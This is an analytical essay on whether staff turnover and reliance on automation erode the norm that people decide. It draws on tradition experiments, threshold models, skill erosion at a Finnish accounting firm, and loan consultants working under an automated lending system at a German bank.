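Ecologists often use "norm" to mean what people take to be normal. The human-authority norm concerns what people think *should* happen, and someone can hold firm views on that even if they are wrong about the past. Laboratory experiments on traditions come closer to this kind of norm, because they show whether newcomers adopt a group's way of doing things.

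Jacobs and Campbell ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (1961). They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone said it moved about 4 inches on average. They seated volunteers with confederates, who posed as ordinary participants and announced distances of around 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, the longest-serving member left and a new volunteer arrived, which counted as one generation.

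The volunteers went along with the confederates and kept giving inflated estimates after the last confederate had left. Traces of the tradition lasted another four or five generations. In the largest groups, which had four members, it took only three more replacements to remove everyone who had ever sat with a confederate. Anyone still exaggerating after that had learned the habit from other volunteers. But the estimates gradually shrank to roughly what people report when they are alone. Each newcomer seems to have compromised between what the others said and what she saw.

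How long a tradition lasts also depends on how hard it is to follow. In *Fate of arbitrary traditions in a laboratory microculture* (1971), Weick and Gilfillan had groups of three play a game in which each player chose a number without consulting the others, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. The first players in each group learned either an easy strategy or a more complicated one. Later generations kept the easy strategy but soon dropped the complicated one.

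Having a person check a machine's decisions is more like the complicated strategy. Reading a loan file takes longer than accepting a score, and staff under pressure will be tempted to skip it. That temptation has little to do with memory, since veterans feel it too. If checking declines in an office, the cause may be the effort it takes, even where recruits know exactly how people used to decide.

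Zucker showed that the setting also matters. In *The role of institutionalization in cultural persistence* (1977), she used the same moving-light illusion but varied what she told participants about their situation. Some simply made judgements alongside another person. She told others that they were in a model organisation whose members would come and go while its work continued. In a third condition, she also gave the more experienced member the post of "Light Operator".

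Participants passed on the exaggerated judgement least faithfully when they saw each other just as individuals, more faithfully in the organisation, and most faithfully when the judgement came from the Light Operator. Those who had learned it from the Light Operator also stuck to it more when someone later contradicted them. Zucker had not offered rewards for agreeing or threatened anyone who disagreed. A likely explanation is that participants heard a stranger's estimate as one person's opinion but took the Light Operator's estimate as the way the job is done.

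In a later review of research on organisations, Zucker (1987) gave two defining features of an institutional practice. People treat it as a fact with the force of a rule, and it belongs to a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. A bank's credit committee has both features. Recruits can learn that the committee must approve any loan above a certain amount, even if they never meet anyone who remembers why the bank set it up. The human-authority norm should survive turnover much better if a committee or a required signature backs it than if it is only the habit of some respected colleagues.

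The same process could equally protect the machine's authority. If every form has a box labelled "system decision", and the manual requires staff to record any departure as an exception, the bank has in effect given the software the role of Light Operator. Recruits might then learn to defer to it as faithfully as Zucker's participants did to theirs.

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most, and nothing of value depended on the answers. They show that a group can keep a tradition after its founders leave, but they don't show how many years a workplace would keep one.

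### How a rule can outlive its reason

Newcomers learn most workplace norms by copying colleagues and being corrected when they make mistakes. Suppose a trainee approves a loan without opening the file, and her supervisor sends it back. She learns that a person is supposed to read the file before approving the loan. In a few years she can correct a new trainee the same way, even if neither she nor her supervisor ever knew why the bank adopted the practice.

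In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) tracked what happens to the reason behind a warning as people pass it on. Participants read about fictional creatures called Glerks. In one version, the text said it was unsafe for Glerks to eat purple berries because the berries were poisonous to them. Participants imagined that they were Glerk parents and wrote down what they would tell their child. Each participant in the next generation read one of these summaries instead of the original text and then wrote their own, and so on for four generations. The researchers used five different dangers, including caves with tigers in them and trees with weak branches, and collected 368 complete chains.

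More and more participants left out the reasons and wrote only an instruction, such as "Don't eat the purple berries". The rule also became stricter. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who read the original text gave an average of 3.48 when asked whether the action was forbidden, which is almost neutral. By the fourth generation the average was 4.32. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Participants still thought the action unsafe, though slightly less so than at the start.

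Partington and colleagues attribute this to two modest biases. Teachers like to be brief, so some leave out the reason. Learners tend to hear a bare "don't" as a prohibition, even if the teacher meant it only as advice. A teacher who never heard the reason cannot pass it on, so a reason lost from the chain rarely comes back.

In this experiment, forgetting made the norm stronger. Something similar could happen at a bank. Suppose the first users of a lending program read every rejection themselves because early versions made mistakes. They would know which cases were safe to skip, but recruits who heard only "never send out a rejection that nobody has read" might treat the rule as absolute.

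There are two reasons to doubt that this would happen with most automated decisions. First, participants had nothing to gain from eating purple berries, whereas a loan officer can finish earlier by not reading files. Second, every chain began with someone warning against the action. Before a bank automated its lending, there was no other way to lend, so nobody needed to tell recruits that a person must make the decision. If nobody made this a rule when the software arrived, recruits had none to inherit.

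People who don't know the reason for a rule can also easily follow it without serving its purpose. A recruit who knows only that a person must sign each rejection may sign 200 of them in a morning, leaving the decisions to the software. She has still kept the rule, and might well be shocked at a colleague who forgot to sign.

### Why a norm can collapse suddenly

Copying and correction work only while enough people take part. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a person prefers to follow a social norm on condition that she believes most people around her follow it too (an *empirical expectation*), and that they think she ought to and may penalise her if she doesn't (a *normative expectation*). Someone who would follow the rule whatever the others did has a personal conviction instead.

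On this account, a loan officer doesn't need to remember making lending decisions by hand to keep reading the files. She will read them if she believes that her colleagues read theirs and would disapprove if she stopped. But if she notices that nobody else reads theirs, she may stop too, even if she still believes that a person should decide.

People seem to be influenced more by what others do than by what others say they should do. In *Do the right thing: but only if others do so* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao had players divide money with a stranger. They told players what earlier players had done, what earlier players thought people ought to do, or both. When the two conflicted, players mostly followed what others had done. A manager who announces that staff must review the machine's decisions may achieve little if recruits can see their colleagues skip the review.

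In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such conditional choices combine into group behavior. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must do something before she will do it too. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins her, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd's average threshold barely changes, but the first rioter riots alone.

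The same reasoning applies to people who stop doing something. Take a lending team of ten in which each member insists that a person read every file, provided at least six of her nine colleagues also insist. Each year a recruit replaces one of the original ten. Suppose first that the recruits never insist, and then that they have the same threshold as everyone else.

| Original members replaced | Number insisting if recruits never do | Number insisting if recruits share the threshold |
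|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |

After three replacements, each of the seven remaining original members sees six others insisting, which is just enough for her to continue. When a fourth leaves, the remaining six each see only five others insisting, and they all stop, though none has changed her view of who should decide or forgotten how she used to do it. Replacement alone would have reduced the number insisting only from seven to six.

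If recruits share the threshold, each one arrives to find nine colleagues insisting and joins in. The bank could replace the whole team this way and keep the norm, even though nobody on the new team had ever made a lending decision without the software.

A collapse is also hard to reverse. Suppose that after the fourth departure the bank replaced its four indifferent recruits with people who shared the original threshold. All ten members would be willing to insist if enough others did, but each would see nobody else insisting, so none would start. Seven people starting together could revive the norm, because each would see six others, but one or two people could not.

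Real thresholds differ from person to person, and colleagues often can't tell who has read a file and who has just clicked "approve". A norm can therefore last longer than in the table, because people still believe that others are checking. An audit showing how little anyone checks could then set off the collapse.

### What the fishers can and cannot tell us about offices

Forgetting can weaken the human-authority norm only if people's support for it depends on remembering how people used to decide. The survey of British birds tentatively suggests that support can depend on memory, but Partington and colleagues' chains show that a norm can also persist without it. Support is most likely to depend on memory where nobody has stated the norm as a rule or attached it to a post, so recruits have little else to learn it from. This dependence is also more likely if following the norm takes effort,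 since people tend to drop demanding traditions first. There must also be too few colleagues left to correct recruits, who would otherwise learn the norm from them.

These conditions are more likely to occur together when a decision passes to a machine gradually, through habit. A bank that announces that software will set its interest rates has to tell its staff who may overrule the software, which gives later recruits a rule to learn. If staff instead agree with the software a little more often each year, nobody has a reason to write such a rule.

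The comparison with fish stocks is imperfect in several respects. A stock usually declines over decades without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a firm that installs software generally has a contract, a date and a manager who can remove the software. Researchers can also often find files showing how people made a decision in 2010, but no one kept comparable records for most fish stocks.

Fishers also learn what is normal largely from their own catches, whereas an office faces questions from outside. Applicants demand to know who turned them down, and auditors and courts may ask the same thing. Recruits bring outside expectations too. Few Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted AI to decide alone who gets a loan, so a typical recruit to a bank probably arrives thinking that a person should have a say, even if she has never made such a decision. But office staff turn over much faster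 than generations of fishers do, so a team can lose everyone who remembers the old way of working within a few years, before outside expectations have changed at all.

The largest difference is whether the change was a loss. Nearly everyone who learns that a bay once had 25 times as many grouper will agree that something has gone wrong. A recruit who reads old loan files might instead find that the officers were slow and inconsistent, or that they turned down people from certain neighbourhoods. She would then know how people used to make the decision, and might be even gladder that they no longer do.

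## Can people notice a machine's decision if they never did the work?

The most detailed evidence comes from a Finnish accounting firm that withdrew a program its staff had relied on for seven years. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues call the firm AccComp and the program FAMSyst. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. The researchers went there in November 2016 to ask about automation in general and were surprised when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task the program used to do. They continued to study the subject until September 2020. In all, they held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the company that sold FAMSyst and one at a national association of accounting firms.

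FAMSyst was much simpler than today's AI. According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), it followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

### The task FAMSyst did

When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. They calculate it separately for the company's own accounts and its tax return, under different rules. For example, a company that pays €10,000 for a machine might write off €2,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year.

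| End of year | Value in the accounts | Value for tax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €7,500 | €500 |
| 2 | €6,000 | €5,625 | €375 |
| 3 | €4,000 | €4,219 | −€219 |
| 4 | €2,000 | €3,164 | −€1,164 |
| 5 | €0 | €2,373 | −€2,373 |

An accountant has to track this gap every year for every machine, vehicle and building. If nobody does, the figures stop matching, and after a few years it is hard to find where the mismatch began.

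The work also takes judgement. For example, Finnish companies can sometimes enter depreciation in their accounts but hold it back from the tax return. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues note in an earlier paper on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), that official guidance gives accountants little practical help with this work. Accountants learn mostly by handling cases. A program that does the work therefore makes some choices as well as calculations, though these choices are minor compared with deciding who gets a loan.

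### Seven years of trust

AccComp installed FAMSyst in 2008. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and which depreciation method to use, and the program did the rest. Its reports looked just like the tax office's own form. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, said "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Before FAMSyst, the accountants often had to talk to tax officials about errors and unclear entries. These conversations mostly stopped because there were now hardly any errors.

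Accountants could press F1 to see how the program had calculated a figure, but few did. AccComp made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside courses on new tax rules and then taught the rest of the team. The firm encouraged the others to attend too but did not require it. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the vendor would build any new rule into the program anyway. If tax officials asked about an unusual item, FAMSyst had usually prepared a reply. Amy's colleague Mary said she just copied it and sent it. The accountants remained legally responsible for what they sent.

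In 2015 AccComp's senior managers withdrew FAMSyst and moved all accounting to one central system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had told them which features they wanted, but the managers did not act on every request, and the accountants could not name everything they needed. Sue recalled that the people planning the change took one function for a "luxury feature" and left it out. That function allocated the yearly differences between the accounts and the tax figures, like those in the last column of the table.

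Within months, clients and the tax agency were asking about mismatches in AccComp's balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the differences since the change, and Sue said the team noticed this only after a year. The key user, who disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst, had left the firm and taken much of its remaining expertise. AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to trace the differences and correct the reports. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures from then on.

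The accountants then relearned the work. They opened old client files in an offline version of FAMSyst and worked backwards from its figures to its method. They also studied tax law, wrote manuals and took courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The old files partly replaced what a colleague might have remembered, but the accountants opened them only after they knew something was missing.

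### What Amy did not know

Amy explained the missing entries by saying that the team "kind of didn't even know" that FAMSyst did certain things, or that somebody had to do them. If she did not know a step existed, she could hardly notice that the program was handling it. Her remark is the clearest evidence for the second link in the claim about turnover, that people without a reference point fail to notice the delegation.

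She did know that FAMSyst handled fixed assets and that she answered for the results, but she did not notice one step within the program's work. Similarly, a loan officer might know that software scores applicants but not that it also chooses which of each applicant's debts to count. People can easily overlook this kind of delegation even in an office where everyone can see the software at work.

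The remark gives less support to the third link, that people do not object to what they have not noticed. Amy's ignorance kept her from asking for more automation, not from defending a person's right to decide. After the change, the accountants pleaded with their managers to automate the work again, mainly because doing it by hand took so long. The managers refused at first because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves rather than depend on an IT system for it.

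AccComp's staff still believed that people should check the machine's work. Jennifer, who had been at the firm for only a year, said that automation does not remove the need to keep checking. She probably joined around the time the firm withdrew FAMSyst, so she cannot have learned this from years of doing the work there without it. But the researchers spoke to her after the errors were discovered, when everyone at AccComp had a reason to say that checking matters.

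### Did it matter who had done the work before?

The people the researchers interviewed had learned fixed-asset accounting at different times, which allows a rough comparison.

| Person | Experience of the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sue, accountant | Experienced before FAMSyst | Became unsure how to do the task |
| John, team leader | Knew the work before joining AccComp, around 2008 | Recognised the loss of skill only after the withdrawal |
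| Amy, accountant | Joined around the time FAMSyst arrived | Did not know that some steps existed |
| Mary, accountant | Joined around the time FAMSyst arrived, or a little later | Copied the program's replies to the tax office |
| Carol, director | Highly proficient, with three years at AccComp | Was surprised by what the accountants could not explain |

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) distinguish Sue's deskilling from Amy's never-skilling, since Amy had not done this work before FAMSyst. Sue's earlier experience gave her a reference point that might have helped her notice what Amy could not, but by her own account she was part of the team that took a year to notice the missing entries. John had understood how complicated the work was when he helped bring in FAMSyst, and he did not see the problem coming either.

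Sue may be an imperfect test because she did mainly basic accounting before the withdrawal, with some fixed-asset work, and may never have known this part of the job thoroughly. Still, nothing in the interviews suggests that the veterans noticed the missing step before their younger colleagues did.

Carol fits the claim better. She once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. Carol said this was completely against her principles. She knew the work well enough to recognise that the answer didn't explain the numbers.

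But Carol had also spent far less time around FAMSyst than Sue, and she managed the unit instead of preparing its reports. Years of relying on the program may have mattered more than how each of them first learned the work. Sue's reference point would then have faded, much as people forget how common a bird used to be. If so, turnover could help, because a newcomer who learned the job elsewhere might notice what long-serving staff no longer do. Carol's example supports this only weakly, because she seems to have joined about two years before the withdrawal and the researchers report no warning from her in that time.

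The comparison has other weaknesses. Only four of the employees had experienced the loss of skill first-hand. They described it after it had caused trouble, in some interviews five years after FAMSyst's withdrawal, and nobody had tested their skills before or during the years it was in use. The two papers also differ on some points. In 2018 the researchers wrote that AccComp had used the program for over a decade and that Amy had none of the manual skills to begin with. In 2023 they gave seven years, and credited Amy and Mary with significant experience of standard cases. The researchers took some care in the interviews, for instance by not mentioning "skill erosion" until the interviewee did, but they set out to learn how skills erode, not to compare cohorts.

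Firms often lose a useful function when they replace a program, because nobody wrote down everything the old one did. This more ordinary explanation could account for the new system's missing allocation function, but not for why accountants who were legally responsible for the figures took a year to see that something was wrong with them.

### Why nobody saw it while FAMSyst worked

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened at AccComp with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". Someone who is always tired can sleep better or drink coffee. Coffee works sooner, so she neglects her sleep and needs more coffee. At AccComp the burden was a long and difficult task. The accountants could make it easier through practice, by following each step, keeping up with the law and checking the results. But this took effort and helped slowly, whereas FAMSyst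 helped at once.

The researchers describe two loops that then made the accountants more dependent on the program. In the individual loop, an accountant relies on FAMSyst, nothing goes wrong, and she becomes complacent. She pays less attention to the work and her skill declines. Doing the task by hand would now be harder, which gives her more reason to rely on the program.

In the organisational loop, the program frees the accountants' time and the firm gets more done. Managers see good results and no harm, so they don't insist on training, and the accountants pay even less attention. John said that nobody recognised the danger, because all was well as long as FAMSyst was in use.

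The accountants could have discovered they had lost the skill only by needing it, and FAMSyst was so reliable that they never did. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said the system was in a way "too perfect" (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*). A less reliable program would have given the accountants regular practice at finding its mistakes and kept them talking to tax officials, who used to ask them to explain their figures.

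The researchers showed their model to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who recognised the problem. Their response suggests the model is plausible but cannot show that each step causes the next. The researchers also say they cannot tell exactly when skills are lost.

Both loops are forms of within-cohort change, since they describe changes in people who stay. Turnover can speed up these changes, because a recruit may start with as little skill as a veteran has after years of relying on the program, and one resignation can remove much of what a team knows. But if nobody had left or joined AccComp between 2008 and 2015, Sue and John would presumably still have stopped checking. The case is therefore better evidence that people stop noticing what a machine does because they have long relied on it than because staff have been replaced.

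### Has anyone found the same thing since?

Most recent work on unnoticed skill loss in accounting adds arguments rather than new observations. *The AI paradox* (Jędrzejka) reviews the literature on how automating basic tasks disrupts accountants' training. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues) turns the AccComp story into a teaching case. Evidence from other jobs is thin too. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), field evidence that people become less capable without AI consists of one contested medical study, a pattern known from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. For software engineers, there are only industry data and self-reports.

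The closest new parallel is a study of hospital staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 of them through the first year of using an AI program that drafts treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a planner who normally drafted three or four versions by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the program's version. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at working by hand. A doctor with 16 years' experience said, "My intuition is rusting," while an administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

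Ehsan and colleagues found that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the program, while less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure, even in complex cases. They think people without a strong grounding from before AI are probably most at risk. This fits the claim about turnover better than anything at AccComp does. But even the newest staff had two years' experience, so all of them had worked without this program for at least a year. The study therefore compares people with more and less practice, none of whom was automation-trained in the strict sense. One of the doctors who noticed the change had only two years' experience, and compared the loss to a muscle shrinking. The researchers had also asked staff at workshops to draw how their relationship with the program was changing, which may have led some to notice things they would otherwise have missed.

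Experience did not clearly help the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed either. One with ten years' experience said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was the person responsible. The recruiter with one year's experience could not name a task she would keep from AI, but she was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she ever lost access to it. She had noticed her dependence even though she had no earlier way of working to compare it with. She may still not have noticed which decisions ChatGPT was shaping.

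Two experiments help explain why managers can miss a loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 354 people solved fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it did worse on the next three problems than the others and were less persistent. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI help led to overestimates of how well they would later do alone. A manager who judges staff by their assisted work could make the same mistake. Both experiments were short, though, and neither tested whether people knew what the AI had done for them.

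Interviews are a poor way to find out, because people cannot report what they have not noticed. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) makes the related point that professionals may not know how much skill they have lost, and that working through AI can feel like practice even if they could no longer do the task alone. Amy could describe her ignorance only because the withdrawal had exposed it.

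A researcher could test for this without waiting for a firm to withdraw its software. She could give staff a finished tax report and ask them to list every choice that went into it. She would compare staff who learned the work by hand with staff who learned it using the software, matching them on how long they had used it, to separate the effect of training from that of reliance. At AccComp in 2014, such a test might have shown whether Sue still remembered the yearly allocations that Amy did not know about.

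## Do loan staff who never set the terms miss the authority to set them?

Amy, the Finnish accountant, could hardly object to a program doing steps of her work that she did not know existed. Loan staff usually know that a computer has assessed the applicant, because they have to tell the applicant the result. They are therefore a good group for testing the third link of the claim about turnover, that newcomers fail to object to the machine's authority. If they know that a machine makes the decision and still don't mind, the human-authority norm could fade even among people who are aware of the delegation.

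### From the officer's judgement to a score

Loan officers used to judge applicants one at a time. Credit scoring replaces much of that judgement with statistics. An analyst takes the records of past borrowers, works out which characteristics went with repayment, and gives each one a weight. A new applicant's score is the sum of her weighted characteristics, and the lender accepts people who score above a cut-off it has chosen.

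Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, traces credit scoring to 1941, when David Durand of the National Bureau of Economic Research used a statistical test to compare good loans with bad ones. Banks showed little interest. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac started a company that tried to sell them scoring, but when it sent a proposal to the 50 biggest lenders in 1958, only one replied. Large retail chains such as Macy's took up scoring in the 1960s, well before most banks did. As late as 1974 an industry representative warned Congress that formal criteria would limit lenders' discretion. He was defending the lender's freedom to use its own money as it liked, not an applicant's right to have a person decide.

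After 1974 scoring spread quickly, first in credit cards and then in mortgages from 1995, when the federally chartered mortgage company Freddie Mac recommended it to its partner lenders. Lenders began using scores for small-business loans at about the same time. *Small Business Loans, Small Banks and a Big Change in Technology* (Feldman, 1997) cites a Federal Reserve survey from early 1997 in which just over 70% of the larger banks that responded used scores for such loans.

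The companies selling scores mainly promised greater accuracy, although Rona-Tas found surprisingly little direct evidence that scores beat loan officers. Scoring was also fast and cheap, protected banks against discrimination lawsuits if their method met federal standards, and gave managers tighter control over their officers. Managers therefore had plenty of reasons to adopt it that were unrelated to what their staff remembered. For most of this history, delegation in lending was an explicit choice.

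The choice did affect whom lenders needed to employ. Feldman pointed out that lenders could replace underwriters, who assess a loan's risk, with software and lower-paid data entry staff. He also stressed that scoring systems did not approve or refuse applicants by themselves. A lender might accept everyone above one score, refuse everyone below another, and have an underwriter review the rest.

Training changed too. In Banking Exchange's *Have we slimmed credit training too much?*, the retired banker Ed O'Leary, who started at the Bank of New York in 1964, describes how a large bank used to train its loan officers. Trainees spent 18 to 24 months in the credit department, learning every job in it under strict supervisors. They copied borrowers' financial statements into a standard layout by hand and wrote their own analysis of whether the borrower could repay. O'Leary accepts that scoring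 models predict well, but he fears that newer lenders cannot "get behind the numbers". This is one veteran's opinion about skill, and he does not say whether newer lenders mind having less to decide.

### One application, before and after

The best evidence on that question comes from Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of a German banking group with about 135,000 employees. They call the bank Main Finance and its lending system CleverLoan. Main Finance had worked with the system's supplier since 2001, at first using a tool that only made recommendations, which loan consultants could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017 approves or refuses private loans of up to $100,000 and sets their terms, and the consultant cannot overrule it. The researchers held 64 interviews in 2019: 39 with loan consultants, 14 with the bank's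 managers and 11 with people at the supplier.

They illustrate the change with a customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and Sarah, a consultant who has known him for years. Under the old system, Tim explains his plans and circumstances in her office. Sarah is inclined to lend to him and gives him a list of documents to bring. Two weeks later, she sees from them that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. Because she knows him, she approves the loan anyway and sets the terms. Another department checks the paperwork, Tim signs the following week, and the money arrives five days after that.

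With CleverLoan, Sarah types in Tim's details, such as his profession and marital status, and clicks "make request". A few minutes later the screen shows a refusal and how to explain it: Tim has too much debt and should apply again after repaying his other loans. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate. Sarah might once have accepted, but now she has to say no. If CleverLoan had approved the loan, he would have had the money the same day.

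Sarah overlooked two warning signs for a man she knew, and the bank blamed its high default rate on this kind of inconsistent, personal judgement. A machine's better decisions may make the loss of human authority harmless, but that is a separate question from whether anyone notices or minds the loss.

People also still have authority over lending at Main Finance, but the consultants who meet customers do not. After 2015, the system's data showed that recent arrivals in Germany were more likely to default, and CleverLoan began refusing anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve that rule. Consultants have no say in such rules, and the supplier does not tell them or their managers how the system weighs an application.

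### Two groups in the same job

Some of the consultants had decided loans themselves before CleverLoan, while others became consultants only after it arrived. Most of the second group seem to have moved up from posts such as reception or the service desk, and the rest were new hires. In this report, the first group is "hand-trained" and the second is "automation-trained", although many in the first group had a recommendation on the screen when they decided.

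| | Decided loans before CleverLoan | Became consultants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier position | Qualified loan consultant | Service desk, reception or new to the bank |
| Earlier authority over loans | Approved or refused them and set the terms | None |
| Tasks now | Enter the customer's data and pass on the decision | The same |
| How they see themselves | Data entry assistants, or the system's servants | Consultants who accompany the customer |
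| How they see CleverLoan | A threat | An improvement |

The consultants trained to make loan decisions by hand had been proud of their authority. One compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Another said that now "I just enter the data", which anyone could do. Most felt that CleverLoan had deskilled them and that the job had lost standing. Some focused on work that the system affected less, such as advising customers on savings and pensions. Some also tried to regain influence over loan decisions in ways the bank had not authorised, and the supplier introduced software to detect this.

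The automation-trained consultants liked the same features that their colleagues resented. One former service employee was glad that the system made the decision because "you can't actually make mistakes". Another found refusals much nicer to deliver because she could show the customer the result on the screen and did not have to defend it in a long discussion. These consultants' main complaint was that they sometimes could not explain a refusal convincingly.

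### Is it memory or promotion?

The Main Finance comparison is the closest available for the third link. Opinion polls mostly ask people who have never worked in lending, and at the accounting firm the veterans, like everyone else, had stopped noticing the program's work. At Main Finance, both groups work for the same bank, use the same software and have the same job description. They differ in whether they ever made the decision, and those who never did were much less likely to object to staff no longer making it.

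The automation-trained consultants knew that CleverLoan made the decisions, and mentioned this as one of the job's advantages. They also knew that their colleagues had once made these decisions themselves. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why they didn't object, and reminding them that a machine was deciding would not make them object.

Promotion may explain the acceptance better than missing memories do. A receptionist who becomes a loan consultant gains status and more interesting work. She could not have had the job if it still required her to decide loans, so she has good reason to like the system that decides them. The hand-trained consultants lost status through the same change. The two groups could therefore disagree about it even if they held identical views on who should make decisions.

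A case from another industry supports this explanation. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied recruiters at a global consumer goods company who used to choose which applicants senior managers would interview. The managers often dismissed their choices because they thought they knew better who would succeed. In 2018 the company introduced an AI tool that made the selection. Like the hand-trained loan consultants, the recruiters remembered making a decision that was no longer theirs, yet they saw the tool as an opportunity. They could now show managers its scores and graphs instead of relying on expertise that the managers doubted. Remembering a decision therefore does not by itself make people object to losing it, since they can welcome the loss when it improves their standing.

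It is also unclear how far the hand-trained consultants were defending the norm. Many of their complaints were about self-esteem, reputation and the fear that their skills had become useless. Others were closer to a view about how lending should work, such as the complaint that they could not enter information the system had no field for. But the interviews were about how people saw their own profession, and a consultant could resent her demotion while thinking that, on the whole, the machine should decide. An automation-trained consultant could enjoy her new job and still believe that a person should look at a refused customer's case.

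Another reason for caution is that Strich and colleagues first noticed that some consultants stressed the system's benefits and others its drawbacks, and only then looked for what separated the two groups. They found that the critical difference was earlier lending experience. A difference found this way is more likely to fit by chance, though lending experience is an obvious one to check. Strich and colleagues also do not report how many of the 39 consultants belonged to each group, or how many went against the pattern.

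Finally, the researchers interviewed people only once, about two years after the change. By then, the consultants who hated CleverLoan most may have left. If so, the hand-trained group was originally even unhappier. Those who stayed may have got used to it later.

Following the staff for longer would help to decide between the two explanations, because they predict different things about later recruits. Someone who joins the bank in 2030 to type in data and read out answers will not have moved up from reception thanks to CleverLoan. If the first automation-trained consultants were content because they had been promoted as a result of the system, she may find the work dull and want more say in it. If they were content because they had never decided a loan, she should be content too. The claim about turnover depends on the second prediction.

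### Turnover can also cause delegation

At Main Finance, some of the turnover came before a system took over loan decisions. The bank was short of qualified loan consultants because of what the researchers call an "internal demographic change" and difficulty recruiting new ones. Earlier automation had also left it with surplus service staff whom it did not want to dismiss. With the system making the decisions, these employees could fill the consultants' posts after a short training course. One manager said that even poorly trained staff could now award a loan. Competition from faster online banks, loan defaults and falling profits were also motives for introducing the system.

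This makes the delegation harder to reverse. If Main Finance wanted people to decide small loans again, it would need consultants who could do that, but it has since filled the department with people it would not have considered qualified before. Training them would take time, and many of them like the job partly because they do not have to make decisions.

It can also speed up cohort replacement. Suppose the earlier imaginary bank has 100 hand-trained staff, 80% of whom think a person should decide, and moves 50 people into the department, 40% of whom think so. Average support immediately drops from 80% to 67%, although nobody has left or changed their mind. With 5% annual turnover, the same drop would take about eight years. The 40% is an assumption, and service staff who had watched colleagues decide loans for years might support the norm more than that.

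Newcomers could still learn the norm from hand-trained colleagues, but at Main Finance they had less reason to talk to them. The supplier offers consultants help by live chat and video, which automation-trained consultants liked because they could ask questions without revealing to colleagues what they did not know. The hand-trained consultants wanted to set themselves apart from the newcomers. One said that her new colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline, "because we learned it differently". She was not a neutral judge, but the hand-trained consultants do not seem to have been passing on what they knew. Strich and colleagues recommend that experienced consultants supervise and train the new ones, partly so that someone would recognise an error in the system.

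### What the applicant hears

An applicant can demand that a person review her case only if she knows a machine refused her, and some consultants prefer not to tell her.

Mayer and colleagues also did fieldwork between 2019 and 2025 at what appears to be the same German bank, where they watched consultations and spoke to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. When the system refuses a loan, it produces a page of reasons to help the consultant explain the decision. Many consultants hid this page and gave their own reasons. One said it was convenient to tell customers that inflation had led to new income thresholds, since they had no way of knowing otherwise. Another said that consultants were increasingly dependent on the technology, "but you don't want to admit that to the customer".

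They did this to protect their standing. Customers had always seen them as experts, and the consultants feared that people would stop coming if they knew the consultant only entered data. Some of the system's decisions also baffled them. It rejected one applicant for an "unstable financial situation", and the consultant could not understand why, because the applicant had an above-average income and no debts. His experience let him see that something might be wrong, which a newcomer might have missed, but he had no power to correct it.

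The customers were often puzzled but rarely argued. One consultant told a man his credit history was the problem, and the man replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the man gave up. Others assumed the consultant knew best or decided to try another bank. Since most people apply for a loan only once every few years, consultants seldom found out how unconvincing their explanations were.

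These consultants acted as if they still made the decisions, so customers who believed them saw no loss of human authority to object to. As in the second link, people failed to notice the delegation, but here they missed it because the staff concealed it, regardless of the customers' own experience of lending. The automation-trained consultants who showed customers the refusal on the screen were more open about how the decision was made. Mayer and colleagues do not separate consultants by experience, so it is uncertain whether the hand-trained consultants were the ones hiding the machine's part.

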